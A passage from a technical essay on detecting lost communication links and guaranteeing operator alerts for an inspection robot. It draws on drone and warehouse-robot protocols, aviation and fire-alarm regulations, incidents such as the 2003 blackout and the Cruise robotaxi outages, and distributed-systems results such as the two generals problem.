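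Low bandwidth can delay an alert even when no messages are lost. Suppose the inspection robot's camera produces 4 megabits a second and the link's capacity falls to 2. After ten seconds, 20 megabits of video are waiting to be sent, so a low-battery alert queued behind them arrives ten seconds late. The robot can prevent this by sending alerts ahead of video.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) describes a typical drone command and control (C2) link as a chain of three parts: a radio connection to an antenna, a core network, and a dedicated line or internet connection to the pilot's control unit. If each part works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole link works about 97% of the time. Adding a second, fully independent route of the same quality would raise this to about 99.9%. Using two SIM cards that connect to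 the same mast would not achieve this, because a fault at the mast would cut off both.

The authority is considering a set of measures from JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators. Availability is the probability that an exchange of messages can start when needed. Continuity is the probability that an exchange finishes within its time limit if the service was available at the start. With 99% availability and 98% continuity, about 97% of attempts to send an alert and receive a reply would finish in time. If the time limit passes before the exchange finishes, the sender should switch to an alternative procedure. Another measure, integrity, concerns undetected errors in completed exchanges.

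### When an interruption becomes a loss

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has defined link states for remotely piloted aircraft, and countries copy these into national law. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) is one such version. It has three states:

| State | Condition | What can follow |
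|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The pilot can actively manage the flight in a safe and timely manner | An interruption |
| Lost-link decision | An interruption has begun but has not exceeded the decision time | Return to nominal, or a lost link |
| Lost link | The interruption has lasted longer than the decision time | Return to nominal, but only after the pilot acts |

The lost-link decision time is the longest the link may perform inadequately before the system declares it lost. The regulation doesn't specify this time in seconds and requires only that it suit the airspace.

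An interruption can be complete silence, too much delay or gaps in the data. A link that still delivers every third message can therefore count as lost if it leaves the pilot unable to fly safely for longer than the decision time.

The waiting time is useful because most interruptions are short and the fallback disrupts the patrol. If the inspection robot stopped every time it passed behind a steel tank, it might never finish. But the operator can't intervene while the system waits. At 2.5 m/s, the robot travels 12.5 m during a five-second wait and 75 m during a 30-second one. The designer has to determine how far the robot can safely travel unsupervised before considering how often the radio fails.

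The pilot's action at the end keeps an unstable link from switching the aircraft back and forth between its mission and its fallback. However, the system may never declare an unstable link lost. If the decision time is five seconds and the link repeatedly fails for four seconds and recovers for one, each recovery resets the timer before it runs out, even though the link is down 80% of the time.

A separate alert covers this case. The regulation requires automatic monitoring in both the aircraft and the pilot's station, with an alert to the pilot if any of five things happens:

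- Transmission from either end stops.
- Reception at either end stops.
- The link carries less information than safe control requires.
- An interruption occurs.
- The quality of service falls below the required level.

The last alert can go off while the link still works, which gives the pilot time to turn back or switch to another connection. The regulation also ranks messages by priority. Flight control comes first, flight safety data fourth and routine status data sixth, so important messages can still get through when bandwidth is low.

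### Heartbeats in both directions

To detect a lost link, the robot and the operator's station usually send each other heartbeats and time the gaps between those they receive. The station alerts the operator if the robot's heartbeats stop, and the robot starts its fallback if the station's stop.

The station can't determine from silence alone whether the radio has failed, the battery is flat or the robot has fallen down a stairwell. An accurate alert would read "no contact for 5 seconds" and give the robot's last position, its last battery reading and the fallback it should now be carrying out.

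If the link fails in only one direction, one end may not detect it. If the robot's transmitter breaks, the station receives nothing and raises the alert. The robot still receives the station's heartbeats, so its timer never runs out and it continues the patrol. To fix this, the station can include in each heartbeat the number of the last robot heartbeat it received. If the robot is sending number 418 while the station keeps returning 412, the robot can infer that its messages aren't getting through.

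### Choosing the number of missed heartbeats

Suppose the robot sends one heartbeat a second and the link loses 10% of them at random. The station raises an alarm after three misses in a row. A false alarm begins when one heartbeat arrives and the next three don't, so the number per hour is:

3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 3.2

If the alarm is raised after five misses, the rate is 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.03 false alarms per hour, or about one every 31 hours. Waiting two more seconds appears to remove 99% of the false alarms.

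This calculation assumes that each loss is independent of the one before. Radio losses usually come in bursts, because whatever blocked one heartbeat, such as a tank or a passing lorry, is often still there a second later. Suppose instead that after one miss, the next heartbeat has a 0.8 probability of being lost too. Each gap then lasts five heartbeats on average. With 72 gaps an hour, the link loses 360 of its 3,600 heartbeats, the same 10% as before. The station now raises 72 × 0.8^(k−1) alarms an hour, where k is the number of consecutive misses it waits for.

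| Misses before the alarm | Alarms per hour, independent losses | Alarms per hour, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 46 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 29 |
| 7 | 0.0003 | 19 |
| 15 | Practically none | 3.2 |

When losses come in bursts, the station has to wait for fifteen misses to get the alarm rate that the simple formula predicted for three. The plant therefore can't choose a timeout from the average loss rate alone. It also needs a record of how long the gaps last and where they occur. Most of them may happen behind the same tank, and another access point there may help more than a longer timeout.

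Calling the alarms in the right-hand column false is also debatable, because the robot was out of contact during a seven-second gap. Whether the operator needs to know depends on what the robot could have done in that time.

Suppose the plant improves its coverage and decides that the robot can safely drive for 15 seconds without contact. The rule that the robot shall always alert the operator when the link is degraded could then become:

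> The control station shall show "no contact" after three missed heartbeats and sound an alarm after 15. It shall also alert the operator when fewer than 48 of the last 60 heartbeats have arrived. The robot shall start its lost-link fallback when it has received no heartbeat from the station for 15 seconds, or when the station has confirmed none of the robot's own heartbeats for 15 seconds.

The original rule gave the whole duty to the robot, whereas this version gives the alert to the station.

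### MAVLink heartbeats on drones

Many drones send heartbeats using MAVLink, the message protocol in the drone study by Shankar and colleagues. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, each component broadcasts a heartbeat that gives its type, flight mode and status. Other components treat the sender as connected while its heartbeats arrive regularly. On radio links, heartbeats typically come once a second, and the sender is treated as disconnected after four or five are missed. The designer chooses both numbers to suit the connection.

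A component may stop sending everything except heartbeats if it receives no heartbeats from the other end. A ground station therefore has to keep broadcasting heartbeats even when it has no commands to send. Otherwise, the drone might stop sending battery data although the link still works.

The timer needs to allow for some delay as well as loss. In *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, a thread on the PX4 discussion forum, a user reports that the ground station program QGroundControl disconnected from a prototype right after the vehicle's heartbeat arrived a fraction of a second late. This is one user's diagnosis, but a program that waits exactly 1.0 seconds for each heartbeat will treat one that takes 1.1 seconds as missing.

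A ground station can also miss a lost link by monitoring the wrong connection. Some drones have a second computer that forwards the autopilot's messages to the ground. If the autopilot crashes, that computer can keep its network connection to the station open, so a program that checks only for an open connection will show the drone as connected. The station has to track the time since the autopilot's last heartbeat message.

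A heartbeat can also continue after the program it represents has failed. MAVLink's documentation warns developers not to send heartbeats from a separate thread, a part of the program that runs independently and does not detect faults elsewhere. If the inspection robot's navigation software froze while such a thread kept running, the station would still receive a normal heartbeat every second from a robot that could no longer navigate.

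### The last will in warehouse robots

Factories and warehouses often connect their robots through MQTT, a protocol in which a central server, called a broker, forwards each message to the programs that subscribe to that message's topic. OASIS, which publishes the MQTT standard, lists among the protocol's features a way to notify others when a client disconnects abnormally. The client leaves a message, called the last will, with the broker in advance for this purpose.

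VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), better known as VDA 5050, uses it to connect robots from different manufacturers to one fleet control program. VDA is the German car industry association. In version 3.0.0 of its recommendation, the process works like this:

1. When the robot connects, it gives the broker a last will that reads "CONNECTION_BROKEN".
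2. The robot publishes "ONLINE".
3. The robot and the broker exchange heartbeats.
4. If the robot disconnects on purpose, it publishes "OFFLINE" first.
5. If the connection ends unexpectedly, the broker publishes the last will, and the fleet control learns of the loss.

The broker keeps the latest of these messages and sends it to anyone who subscribes later, so a control station that restarts during an outage still receives notice of which robots are missing. But the robot writes its last will when it connects, so the message's timestamp is always out of date. A screen that displayed it could show a robot as lost since 8:00 even though it disappeared at 14:30.

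MQTT can take longer than MAVLink to detect a lost link. The client chooses a keep-alive interval, and the broker must close the connection after one and a half intervals without a message. With a 15-second interval, the broker waits up to 22.5 seconds, in which the inspection robot can drive 56 m. MQTT 5.0 can add a delay before the broker publishes the will. An Alibaba Cloud example sets this delay to ten seconds for an irrigation sensor, which avoids a needless alert if the sensor reconnects in that time. VDA 5050 requires only MQTT 3.1.1, which has no such delay, so the fleet control may have to hold back the alert itself.

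The last will covers only the connection between the robot and the broker. If the broker crashes, it can't publish anything. If the robot's planner freezes while its MQTT program keeps running, the connection stays open and the broker doesn't publish the last will. VDA says that fleet control must not use the connection topic to check a robot's health. The state message serves that purpose, and the robot publishes it after every relevant event and at least every 30 seconds. If fleet control receives no state message for 30 seconds, something is wrong, even if the connection still reads "ONLINE".

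State messages also carry errors, including low battery, which VDA gives as an example of an urgent issue. The robot sends these messages without asking for confirmation, so one can be lost. The next state message repeats any error that is still active, so a lost message delays the alert by up to 30 seconds. Only the connection messages use MQTT's "at least once" setting, which resends a message until the receiver confirms it.

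In VDA 5050, the fleet control releases a route section by section, and a robot that disconnects keeps driving to the end of the released part. If that end is 50 m away and the robot drives at 1 m/s, it drives unsupervised for 50 seconds. The fleet control can shorten this time by releasing less of the route at once, although the robot may then brake more often while it waits for the next section.

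### How fire alarm systems check their lines

Fire alarms may go years without sending a real alarm, so their designers can't assume that a quiet line is working. In a conventional system, the control panel sends a small current through the detector wiring to a resistor at the far end. If a wire breaks, the current stops and the panel gives a trouble signal, distinct from its fire signal. Operator stations for robots can make the same distinction, because an operator responds differently to a robot that reports a blocked path than to one that has stopped reporting.

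The connection from the building to the monitoring centre needs checking too. Recent editions of NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, require a check at least every 60 minutes if the system uses a single communication technology. If it uses more than one, each path needs a check at least every six hours. The European standard EN 50136-1 requires single-path alarm connections to report a failure within a time limit that ranges from 20 seconds to 32 days, depending on the connection's class.

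An hour is reasonable for a building, because a fire is unlikely to start in the same hour that the line fails. It would be far too long for the inspection robot, which could travel 9 km in that time. The rule about checking each path is more useful for robots. If the inspection robot has a Wi-Fi link and a mobile backup, the backup can fail unnoticed while the Wi-Fi works, so the robot should send heartbeats over both.

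### The heartbeat has to reach the screen

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Part of the cause was that alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14.

The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct data and sent it to neighbouring companies, but FirstEnergy's operators received no further alarms and didn't know that the alarm software had failed. At 14:32, a neighbouring company called about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the operator dismissed the information. Between 15:05 and 15:42, that line and two other high-voltage lines failed after touching trees.

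When the main alarm server failed at 14:41, the system moved the stalled alarm program to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, but they did not tell the operators. By 15:08, the IT staff had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed that the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff learned this at 15:42, when an operator told them.

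After the restart, a heartbeat from that server would have looked healthy. The inspection robot's control station could fail in the same way if its network software keeps counting heartbeats after the program that displays alerts has frozen. The heartbeat therefore has to pass through the alert program and change something on the screen, such as a counter that reads "last contact 1 second ago".

Operators may still overlook a counter that has stopped. Some of FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, with the pens drawing the last valid value as a flat line, and apparently nobody noticed. A separate device with its own buzzer is safer because a frozen program can't report its own failure. The robot could send a test alert every minute, and the buzzer would sound if the alert program had not displayed one for 90 seconds. The ICAO-based rules in Sierra Leone similarly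 require the monitoring system to alert the pilot if it fails.

### Commands and alerts that arrive too late

When a link recovers, old messages may arrive all at once. Suppose the operator tells the inspection robot to enter the tank yard while the link is down. Twenty minutes later, when a tanker is unloading there, the link returns, the broker delivers the command and the robot drives in.

Amazon Web Services' guidance on connected vehicles describes how a broker holds messages for an offline vehicle and delivers them when the vehicle reconnects. To prevent outdated commands from reaching the vehicle, the sender can set an expiry time in MQTT 5.0, after which the broker deletes the undelivered message. For a movement command, this could be ten seconds.

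VDA 5050 also covers zones that a robot needs permission to enter. The fleet control can set an expiry time on that permission and extend it with a new message. If the permission expires before the robot enters, the robot has to stay outside. If the robot is already inside, it reports a warning and follows a fallback set in advance for that zone. This works without a link because the robot only has to check its clock, but if the clock is two minutes slow, the robot will use the permission for two minutes too long.

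Sequence numbers let a robot detect old commands without using a clock. VDA 5050 numbers every update to an order, and the robot rejects any update older than the one it has. This doesn't protect against a late command that is still the newest one, such as a command to enter a tank yard, so a robot also needs to check each command's age against a clock.

The inspection robot should keep any alerts it raises while the link is down, because an old alert may explain what happened. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* includes a requirement that a small satellite store its status data while it has no contact with the ground. The robot can do the same and send its current state first when the link returns. The station should then list the stored alerts with their original times. Otherwise, an operator might send someone to move a pallet that left the corridor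 ten minutes ago.

### When a whole fleet loses its connection

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, lost contact with many of its cars at once at least twice in 2022. SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets* (2022), citing internal messages obtained by *WIRED*, reports that nearly 60 cars lost touch with a Cruise server and stopped working across San Francisco over a 90-minute period on the night of 28 June. One eyewitness account listed in the AI Incident Database describes as many as 20 of them standing at one junction for about two hours. Earlier, on 18 May, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars sat in the street.

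DatacenterDynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic* reports that someone had to retrieve each car by hand after the June outage. The article dates the outage to late July, but SFist had already reported it on 8 July. It also quotes an anonymous letter in which a Cruise employee told a California regulator that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity". This is one person's claim, but the two outages are consistent with it.

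Mass stoppages can have causes other than a lost link. When more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026, the police cited only a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). When Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, the company blamed a surge in requests to its remote staff, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

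The Cruise outages show why stopping may work as a fallback for one vehicle but not for sixty. Twenty cars stopped at a junction can block a fire engine, while one is usually just a nuisance. The outages also show a weakness in alerting the operator about each vehicle separately, since sixty lost-link alarms can look like sixty problems when one server caused them all.

Which vehicles stop reporting, and when, can help the operator find the cause. If one vehicle stops, the fault is probably in that vehicle or its radio. If every vehicle stops within the same minute, the fault is probably in something they share, such as the broker, the network or the station. In that case, the station can replace the separate alarms with one that reads "60 vehicles lost since 22:10, shared fault likely". It should also keep its own copy of each vehicle's last position, because staff can't look up positions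 on a server that has failed.

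## What can be guaranteed when the link may fail

Heartbeats make outages easier to notice and backup radios make them less frequent, but no manufacturer can rule them out. A notification requirement therefore has to state what is guaranteed when the link may be down. The table lists four possible guarantees for the inspection robot's low-battery notice, each of which requires more of the link than the one above it.

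| Promise | What the link has to do |
|---|---|
| The robot sends the notice | Nothing |
| The notice eventually arrives | Deliver at least one copy if the robot keeps sending |
| The notice arrives by the deadline | Deliver at least one copy before the deadline, whatever outages occur |
| Both sides know that it arrived, and each can count on the other knowing | Deliver every message within a known time, with a clock that both sides share |

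A plant owner probably expects delivery by a deadline, but the robot can keep only the first promise by itself.

### What repetition can achieve

If the robot keeps repeating the notice, it will eventually arrive unless the link loses every copy. But the robot can't repeat it forever. With the motors off, the 25 Wh reserve lasts long enough to send 150 copies at one a minute. Guaranteeing eventual arrival also sets no deadline, so a notice that arrives two hours late still meets the guarantee.

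No program on the robot can guarantee that a notification arrives by its deadline if an outage can last past that deadline. Suppose the deadline is ten seconds after the low-battery flag comes on, and an outage can last eleven. If an outage begins just as the flag comes on, the link loses every copy of the notification that the robot sends before the deadline, no matter how many it sends or when.

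Retries do improve the odds. If the link loses 30% of messages, each independently of the others, and the robot sends five copies in the ten seconds, the chance that at least one arrives is:

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.76%

Now suppose that for 2% of alerts, an outage lasts the whole time until the deadline. Retries help only with the other 98%, so the chance of delivery with n copies is 0.98 × (1 − 0.3ⁿ).

| Copies sent | Independent losses only | With outages for 2% of alerts |
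|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 91% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 99.76% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | Just under 98% |

Sending more copies over the same link cannot raise the last column above 98%, because the link is out for 2% of alerts. A second link could raise that limit if it fails independently of the first. If the second link is also out for 2% of alerts, both are out at once for 0.04%, and the limit rises to 99.96%.

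A longer deadline also helps when outages are short. If they last 20 seconds on average and follow the same exponential pattern as the corridor blockages, extending the deadline from 10 to 60 seconds reduces the 2% to about 0.16%. The extra 50 seconds won't help much if an access point breaks on Friday evening and nobody repairs it until Monday.

If a pallet stops the robot behind a steel tank that blocks its radio signal, the outage lasts as long as the robot stays there. Driving back to the last place where it had contact would help more than sending the notification another hundred times.

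### The two generals

Even when messages get through, the two sides can't always rely on a joint plan. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument for this in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example. It became famous as the two generals problem after Gray retold it with armies in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978).

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B knows that A is waiting for it, so B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

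No number of messages is enough. To see why, suppose that a plan worked, and take the case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have arrived, because neither general attacks if none arrives.

Suppose instead that the enemy captures the messenger carrying the last of those messages, and every messenger after that. The general who sent the last message sees no difference and still attacks. Under a working plan neither general attacks alone, so the other must attack too, without having received that message. Both generals have then attacked after one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction. So no working plan exists, and the generals can't attack even on a night when every messenger gets through.

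### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained the problem through what each side knows. In their main definition, a person or machine knows a fact if it is true in every situation consistent with what that person or machine has observed so far. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge:

| Message that arrives | What it adds |
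|---|---|
| The robot's notice | The station knows that the battery is low |
| The station's acknowledgement | The robot knows that the station knows |
| The robot's reply | The station knows that the robot knows that the station knows |

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that generals whose plan guarantees they attack together must have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. If messages can be lost, no finite number of them can create that common knowledge.

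Their theorem covers any link on which messages may stop arriving for good at any moment, and on which a side that receives nothing can't rule out that the other side is receiving nothing either. Over such a link, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. For example, if the robot and the station share an exact clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, even with the radio switched off.

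The theorem rules out a guaranteed joint plan in which neither side may act alone. Halpern and Moses also showed that, even if the generals don't have to attack simultaneously, no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow. The robot can still inform the operator, which takes one delivered notice, and learn that the notice arrived, which takes one delivered acknowledgement.

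The generals can coordinate if they accept a small risk that one attacks alone. General A can commit to attacking at dawn and send five messengers, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has a 30% chance of being captured, A attacks alone about once in 400 attempts.

Even a link that never loses a message can leave the two sides without common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly two seconds. Two seconds after sending a notice, the robot knows that the station has it, without any acknowledgement. But the station doesn't know when the robot sent the notice, so it must wait two seconds after receiving it to be sure that the robot knows it arrived. Each further level of "the robot knows that the station knows" takes another two seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

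If the notice includes its sending time and both sides share a clock, two seconds are enough for common knowledge. Real clocks always differ slightly, so the two sides can only come to know something within a short interval of each other. Halpern and Moses say this weaker state is enough for many practical tasks.

### "Wait there" as the timer runs out

The inspection robot is in the tank yard with a low battery. It has alerted the operator and will start back after six minutes without an answer. One second before the time is up, the operator sends "wait there" because a technician can bring a fresh battery. The robot waits if the command takes half a second to arrive, but if it takes two seconds, the robot will already have started back.

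The robot can confirm that it is waiting, but the link may lose the confirmation as well. With 30% loss and one attempt in each direction, there are three possible results:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot waits and the operator receives the confirmation | 49% |
| The robot waits but the operator receives no confirmation | 21% |
| The command never arrives and the robot leaves | 30% |

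If the operator receives no confirmation, there is a 41% chance that the robot is waiting. More retries would improve the odds, but they could never make both sides certain of each other's state.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that the generals can't coordinate their attack because doing so requires common knowledge, which is unattainable over such a link. The plant can't change that, but it can avoid plans that need common knowledge. Until a confirmation arrives, the screen should read "wait requested, robot may be returning", and the technician should be prepared to find the robot in either place, so that a trip may be wasted but nobody gets hurt.

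A confirmation also needs an expiry time. A robot must stop waiting while it still has enough charge to return, so its message should include a time, such as "waiting until 14:20". Otherwise the operator's screen could still show a confirmed wait after the robot has left.

### A slow partner or a dead one

If the control station doesn't answer, the robot can't tell whether the station has crashed or is just slow. Computers that must agree on a value have the same problem. When messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the rest will reach agreement.

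Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied what computers can achieve with a failure detector that makes mistakes. A failure detector is a program that reports which other computers it suspects of having crashed. Completeness means that it eventually suspects every crashed computer, and accuracy limits its suspicion of working ones. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every computer or accurate by suspecting none.

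"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" proves that computers can reach agreement even with failure detectors that make infinitely many mistakes, although some of these detectors are enough only if more than half of the computers keep working. The proof assumes that messages between working computers eventually arrive, so it doesn't solve the two generals problem, in which any message may be lost.

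A heartbeat timeout is a failure detector of this kind. "No contact for 15 seconds" is a suspicion that the station may have to withdraw. A program can lengthen its timeout after each false suspicion, and if delays have any upper limit, it will eventually stop producing false suspicions. A moving robot can't use this method freely, because a longer timeout means it drives longer without supervision. Its designers have to accept some false suspicions and choose a response that does little harm if the station was only slow.

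In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray described two computers connected by a phone line. If the line breaks, each treats the other as down, and both may act as the one in charge. He said that a reliable system needs at least three computers. A plant with a main and a backup control station has the same problem, since both might command the same robot after losing contact with each other. With a third computer, a station can be required to get the agreement of at least one other before it takes charge. One robot and one station can't use this method, because neither is a majority on its own.

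### Which rules a machine can keep

A rule is realizable if a single program for the robot can satisfy it whatever the environment does. The environment decides when the battery runs low, which messages arrive and whether the operator answers. The robot decides what to send and where to drive, using only what has happened so far.

A requirement to send a notice within ten seconds of the flag coming on is realizable if the robot's own hardware works, but a requirement to deliver the notice within ten seconds is not, because the link could stay down for longer than that.

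If a robot must alert the operator ten seconds before the link fails, an engineer can find the moment when it should have sent the alert in the recording of any patrol. But no program can always send the alert on time, because it can't reliably predict when the link will fail. The European rule for class C5 and C6 drones avoids part of this difficulty by requiring an alert when the link is likely to fail, which software can estimate from the signal.

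A robot can still satisfy a realizable rule vacuously, for example by staying on its charger so that it never meets a blocked path. The specification therefore also has to require the patrol.

Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with rules that depend on the environment. Each part of the system gets a contract: if certain assumptions hold, the part guarantees a certain result. For the low-battery notice, the contracts could be:

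- Robot: if the flag comes on, it sends five copies, one every two seconds, beginning at once.
- Network: if the robot sends five such copies, at least one reaches the station within two seconds of being sent.
- Control station: if a copy arrives, the notice is on the screen within two seconds.

The system sends the last copy of the notice after eight seconds, so it appears on the operator's screen within twelve. Engineers can test each part against its own contract. Shankar and colleagues take a similar approach in their drone project, where requirements include assumptions about the environment and each software module has a contract.

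If two contracts are circular, both sides can keep them by doing nothing. This happens when the robot has to report only after the station asks, and the station has to ask only after the robot reports. To avoid this, one side needs a duty to send the first message without waiting for the other.

A more serious limit is that a contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. In the earlier example, the network fails to meet its contract for at least 2% of alerts, so the robot needs another rule for those cases that doesn't depend on the link.

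### Acknowledge or fall back

The promise that the operator is always told can give way to this rule, in which T is the time allowed:

> Within T of starting an alert, either the robot has received an acknowledgement of that alert or it has begun its fallback.

For the low battery in the tank yard, T is six minutes and the fallback is the drive to the charger. The robot can keep this rule using only its own clock:

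1. When the alert starts, the robot starts a timer that runs out slightly before T.
2. If an acknowledgement arrives before the timer runs out, the rule is satisfied.
3. If none has arrived by then, the robot begins its fallback, and the rule is satisfied.
4. One of these two cases must apply, because the robot can check its own memory for an acknowledgement.

This proof assumes nothing about the link. If the link fails for a week, the robot still begins its fallback on time.

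The margin implied by "slightly before" has to be long enough to cover the robot's own delays. Suppose the software checks the timer every 0.1 seconds, the fallback takes up to 0.5 seconds to begin, and the clock may run slow by one part in a thousand. A timer set to 359 seconds then runs out after at most 359.4 seconds of real time, and even with the other two delays, the fallback begins by 360 seconds.

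The specification must also define which acknowledgement stops the timer. If the alert is meant to get a human decision, the timer should continue after an automatic reply from the station, until the operator responds. The reply must include the alert's number, or a late reply to an earlier alert could stop the timer for a newer one.

An operator may also acknowledge the alert and then do nothing, which satisfies the rule while the battery keeps draining. An acknowledgement should therefore postpone the fallback only for a limited time, and never past the point where the robot has just enough charge to get home.

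Under this rule, the robot will sometimes begin its fallback even though the station has the notice, because the link can lose acknowledgements too. Suppose the station replies automatically to each copy it receives, with the earlier ten-second deadline and five copies. With 30% loss in each direction, a copy and its reply both arrive 49% of the time. Including the outages, the robot receives a reply for 0.98 × (1 − 0.51⁵) ≈ 94.6% of alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts, it would begin its fallback about 54 times, and in about 31 of those the station would already have the notice. This is a good reason to allow more than ten seconds if the robot can safely wait.

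### What the operator can infer from the clock

A time limit also lets the operator know, without a message, when the robot's permission to move has expired. Suppose the station permits the robot to move in the tank yard until 14:00:00 and normally extends that limit every few seconds. The link fails, and the operator wants to send a technician into the yard. The station stops extending the limit and looks up the latest expiry time it has sent, because the robot may have received that extension.

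Suppose a robot must brake to a stop when its permission to move expires at 14:00:00. If its clock and the station's differ by at most two seconds and it needs three seconds to brake, it should be stationary by 14:00:05 on the station's clock. The operator can infer this without hearing from the robot, because both sides accepted the rule before the link failed. The expiring zone permissions in VDA 5050 can support this inference, provided the fallback for the zone is to stop.

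The inference is only as reliable as the robot's timer and brakes, so a technician who enters the yard still needs ordinary protections, such as a way to isolate the robot's motors.

### The assumptions that remain

The acknowledge-or-fall-back rule removes the link from the list of things that have to work. Five assumptions remain:

- The robot has detected the contingency.
- The timer works and the software acts on it.
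- An acknowledgement is genuine and belongs to this alert.
- The robot can still carry out the fallback.
- The fallback is safe in that place.

Detection is the weakest of these for sensor failures. If oil on the scanner causes a failure that the robot doesn't detect, neither the alert nor its timer starts. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the robot drive only if its monitor has confirmed within the last ten seconds that the scanner passed its checks. If the monitor crashes, the robot then switches to its fallback instead of driving on without an alert. The rule doesn't help if the monitor wrongly passes a dirty scanner.

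The timer also needs protection in case the navigation program freezes. A watchdog, a separate circuit that the main program has to reset regularly, can cut power to the motors when the resets stop. Spring-loaded brakes close when they lose power, so they work even with a flat battery.

These assumptions can stop being true after delivery, for example when the plant replaces the brakes or redraws the map. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes a framework that links each monitored assumption to the safety claim that depends on it. If a monitor detects a violation, the framework reopens the claim for review.

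### When stopping is not safe

The main objection to the rule is that it may only replace one danger with another. A robot that stops on a railway crossing has started its fallback on time but is still in the path of a train. Cruise's stranded cars blocked junctions, and a drone with a flat battery can't hover. If the fallback is always to stop, it can be fatal even though the proof is correct.

Designers can answer this by choosing the fallback according to location. The inspection robot's map could store one for each area:

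| Where the robot is | Fallback | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | Stop and switch on the warning lights | Brakes and lights |
| In front of an emergency exit | Move to the nearest parking place | Scanner, motors and a little charge |
| Railway crossing or road | Drive clear of it, then stop | Scanner, motors and free space ahead |
| Tank yard | Return to the charger | Scanner, motors and enough charge for the trip |

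The choice also depends on what has gone wrong. The nuclear inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* halts when radiation is very high but ends its mission when the battery is too low. Halting keeps the robot from wandering off, but it leaves the robot in high radiation, where people may have to go to fetch it. Backing out to the last place with a low reading might be better if the way is clear.

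A fallback that involves driving can fail after it has begun, for example if a pallet blocks the robot's way to the charger. The specification can therefore set a second time limit for reaching the safe place and list what to do if the robot misses that limit. For the tank yard, the order could be the charger, then the nearest parking place, then a stop outside the traffic lanes. The last option should depend on as little working equipment as possible.

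Some combinations of fault and location leave no good option. If the scanner fails on a crossing, driving on could injure a pedestrian and staying could cause a collision with a train. The plant's safety engineers have to weigh these risks beforehand, and might decide to let the robot crawl the last five metres using its contact bumper. The robot also has to know where it is. If its position estimate fails, it can work out its position for a short distance from the last reliable estimate and a count of wheel turns, but its calculated position on the map becomes less reliable with every metre.

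It is easier to keep a robot from getting stranded in an unsafe place if the check happens before it enters. The rule for railway crossings works for any area where stopping is unsafe. The robot waits outside unless it can leave again without the link or the operator. Because it could still break down halfway across, the plant also needs protection that doesn't depend on the robot, such as a detector on the crossing that can warn approaching trains.

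## Whether the operator notices and can respond

A fallback limits the harm when nobody answers, but it usually interrupts the patrol, so it is still better for the operator to respond. To do that, the operator has to notice the notification after it arrives, understand it and have time to deal with it.

### A number on the screen without an alert

On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 small drones over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, for a light show. Strong wind pushed them out of position, and 427 ended up in the water. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the pilot's screen showed the wind speed throughout the flight.

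The drones' wind limit was 8 m/s. Twenty seconds after the launch command, the top right corner of the screen showed a wind speed of 9.9 m/s, but there was no sound or warning message. Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the display existed. It had come with a software update on which the company gave no formal training. About 36 seconds later, the swarm began moving towards the show area, where the reading reached 18.5 m/s.

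By the time of the 9.9 m/s reading, 85 drones were also showing errors. The software coloured errors by the response they needed: red for immediate action, orange for a drone that would return by itself, and blue for one that the pilot only had to watch. Being out of position was a blue error, which is sensible for one drone that has drifted by a metre. But 85 errors at once were a sign that the wind was too strong for the whole swarm, and the crew did not recognise this. A fleet display therefore needs a separate alert for when many minor errors occur at once.

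The ATSB listed the lack of a wind alert as a factor that increased risk, but not as a cause, because investigators couldn't determine whether an alert would have drawn the crew's attention to both the display and the limit. It recommended that the manufacturer add one. The pilot said they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind reading.

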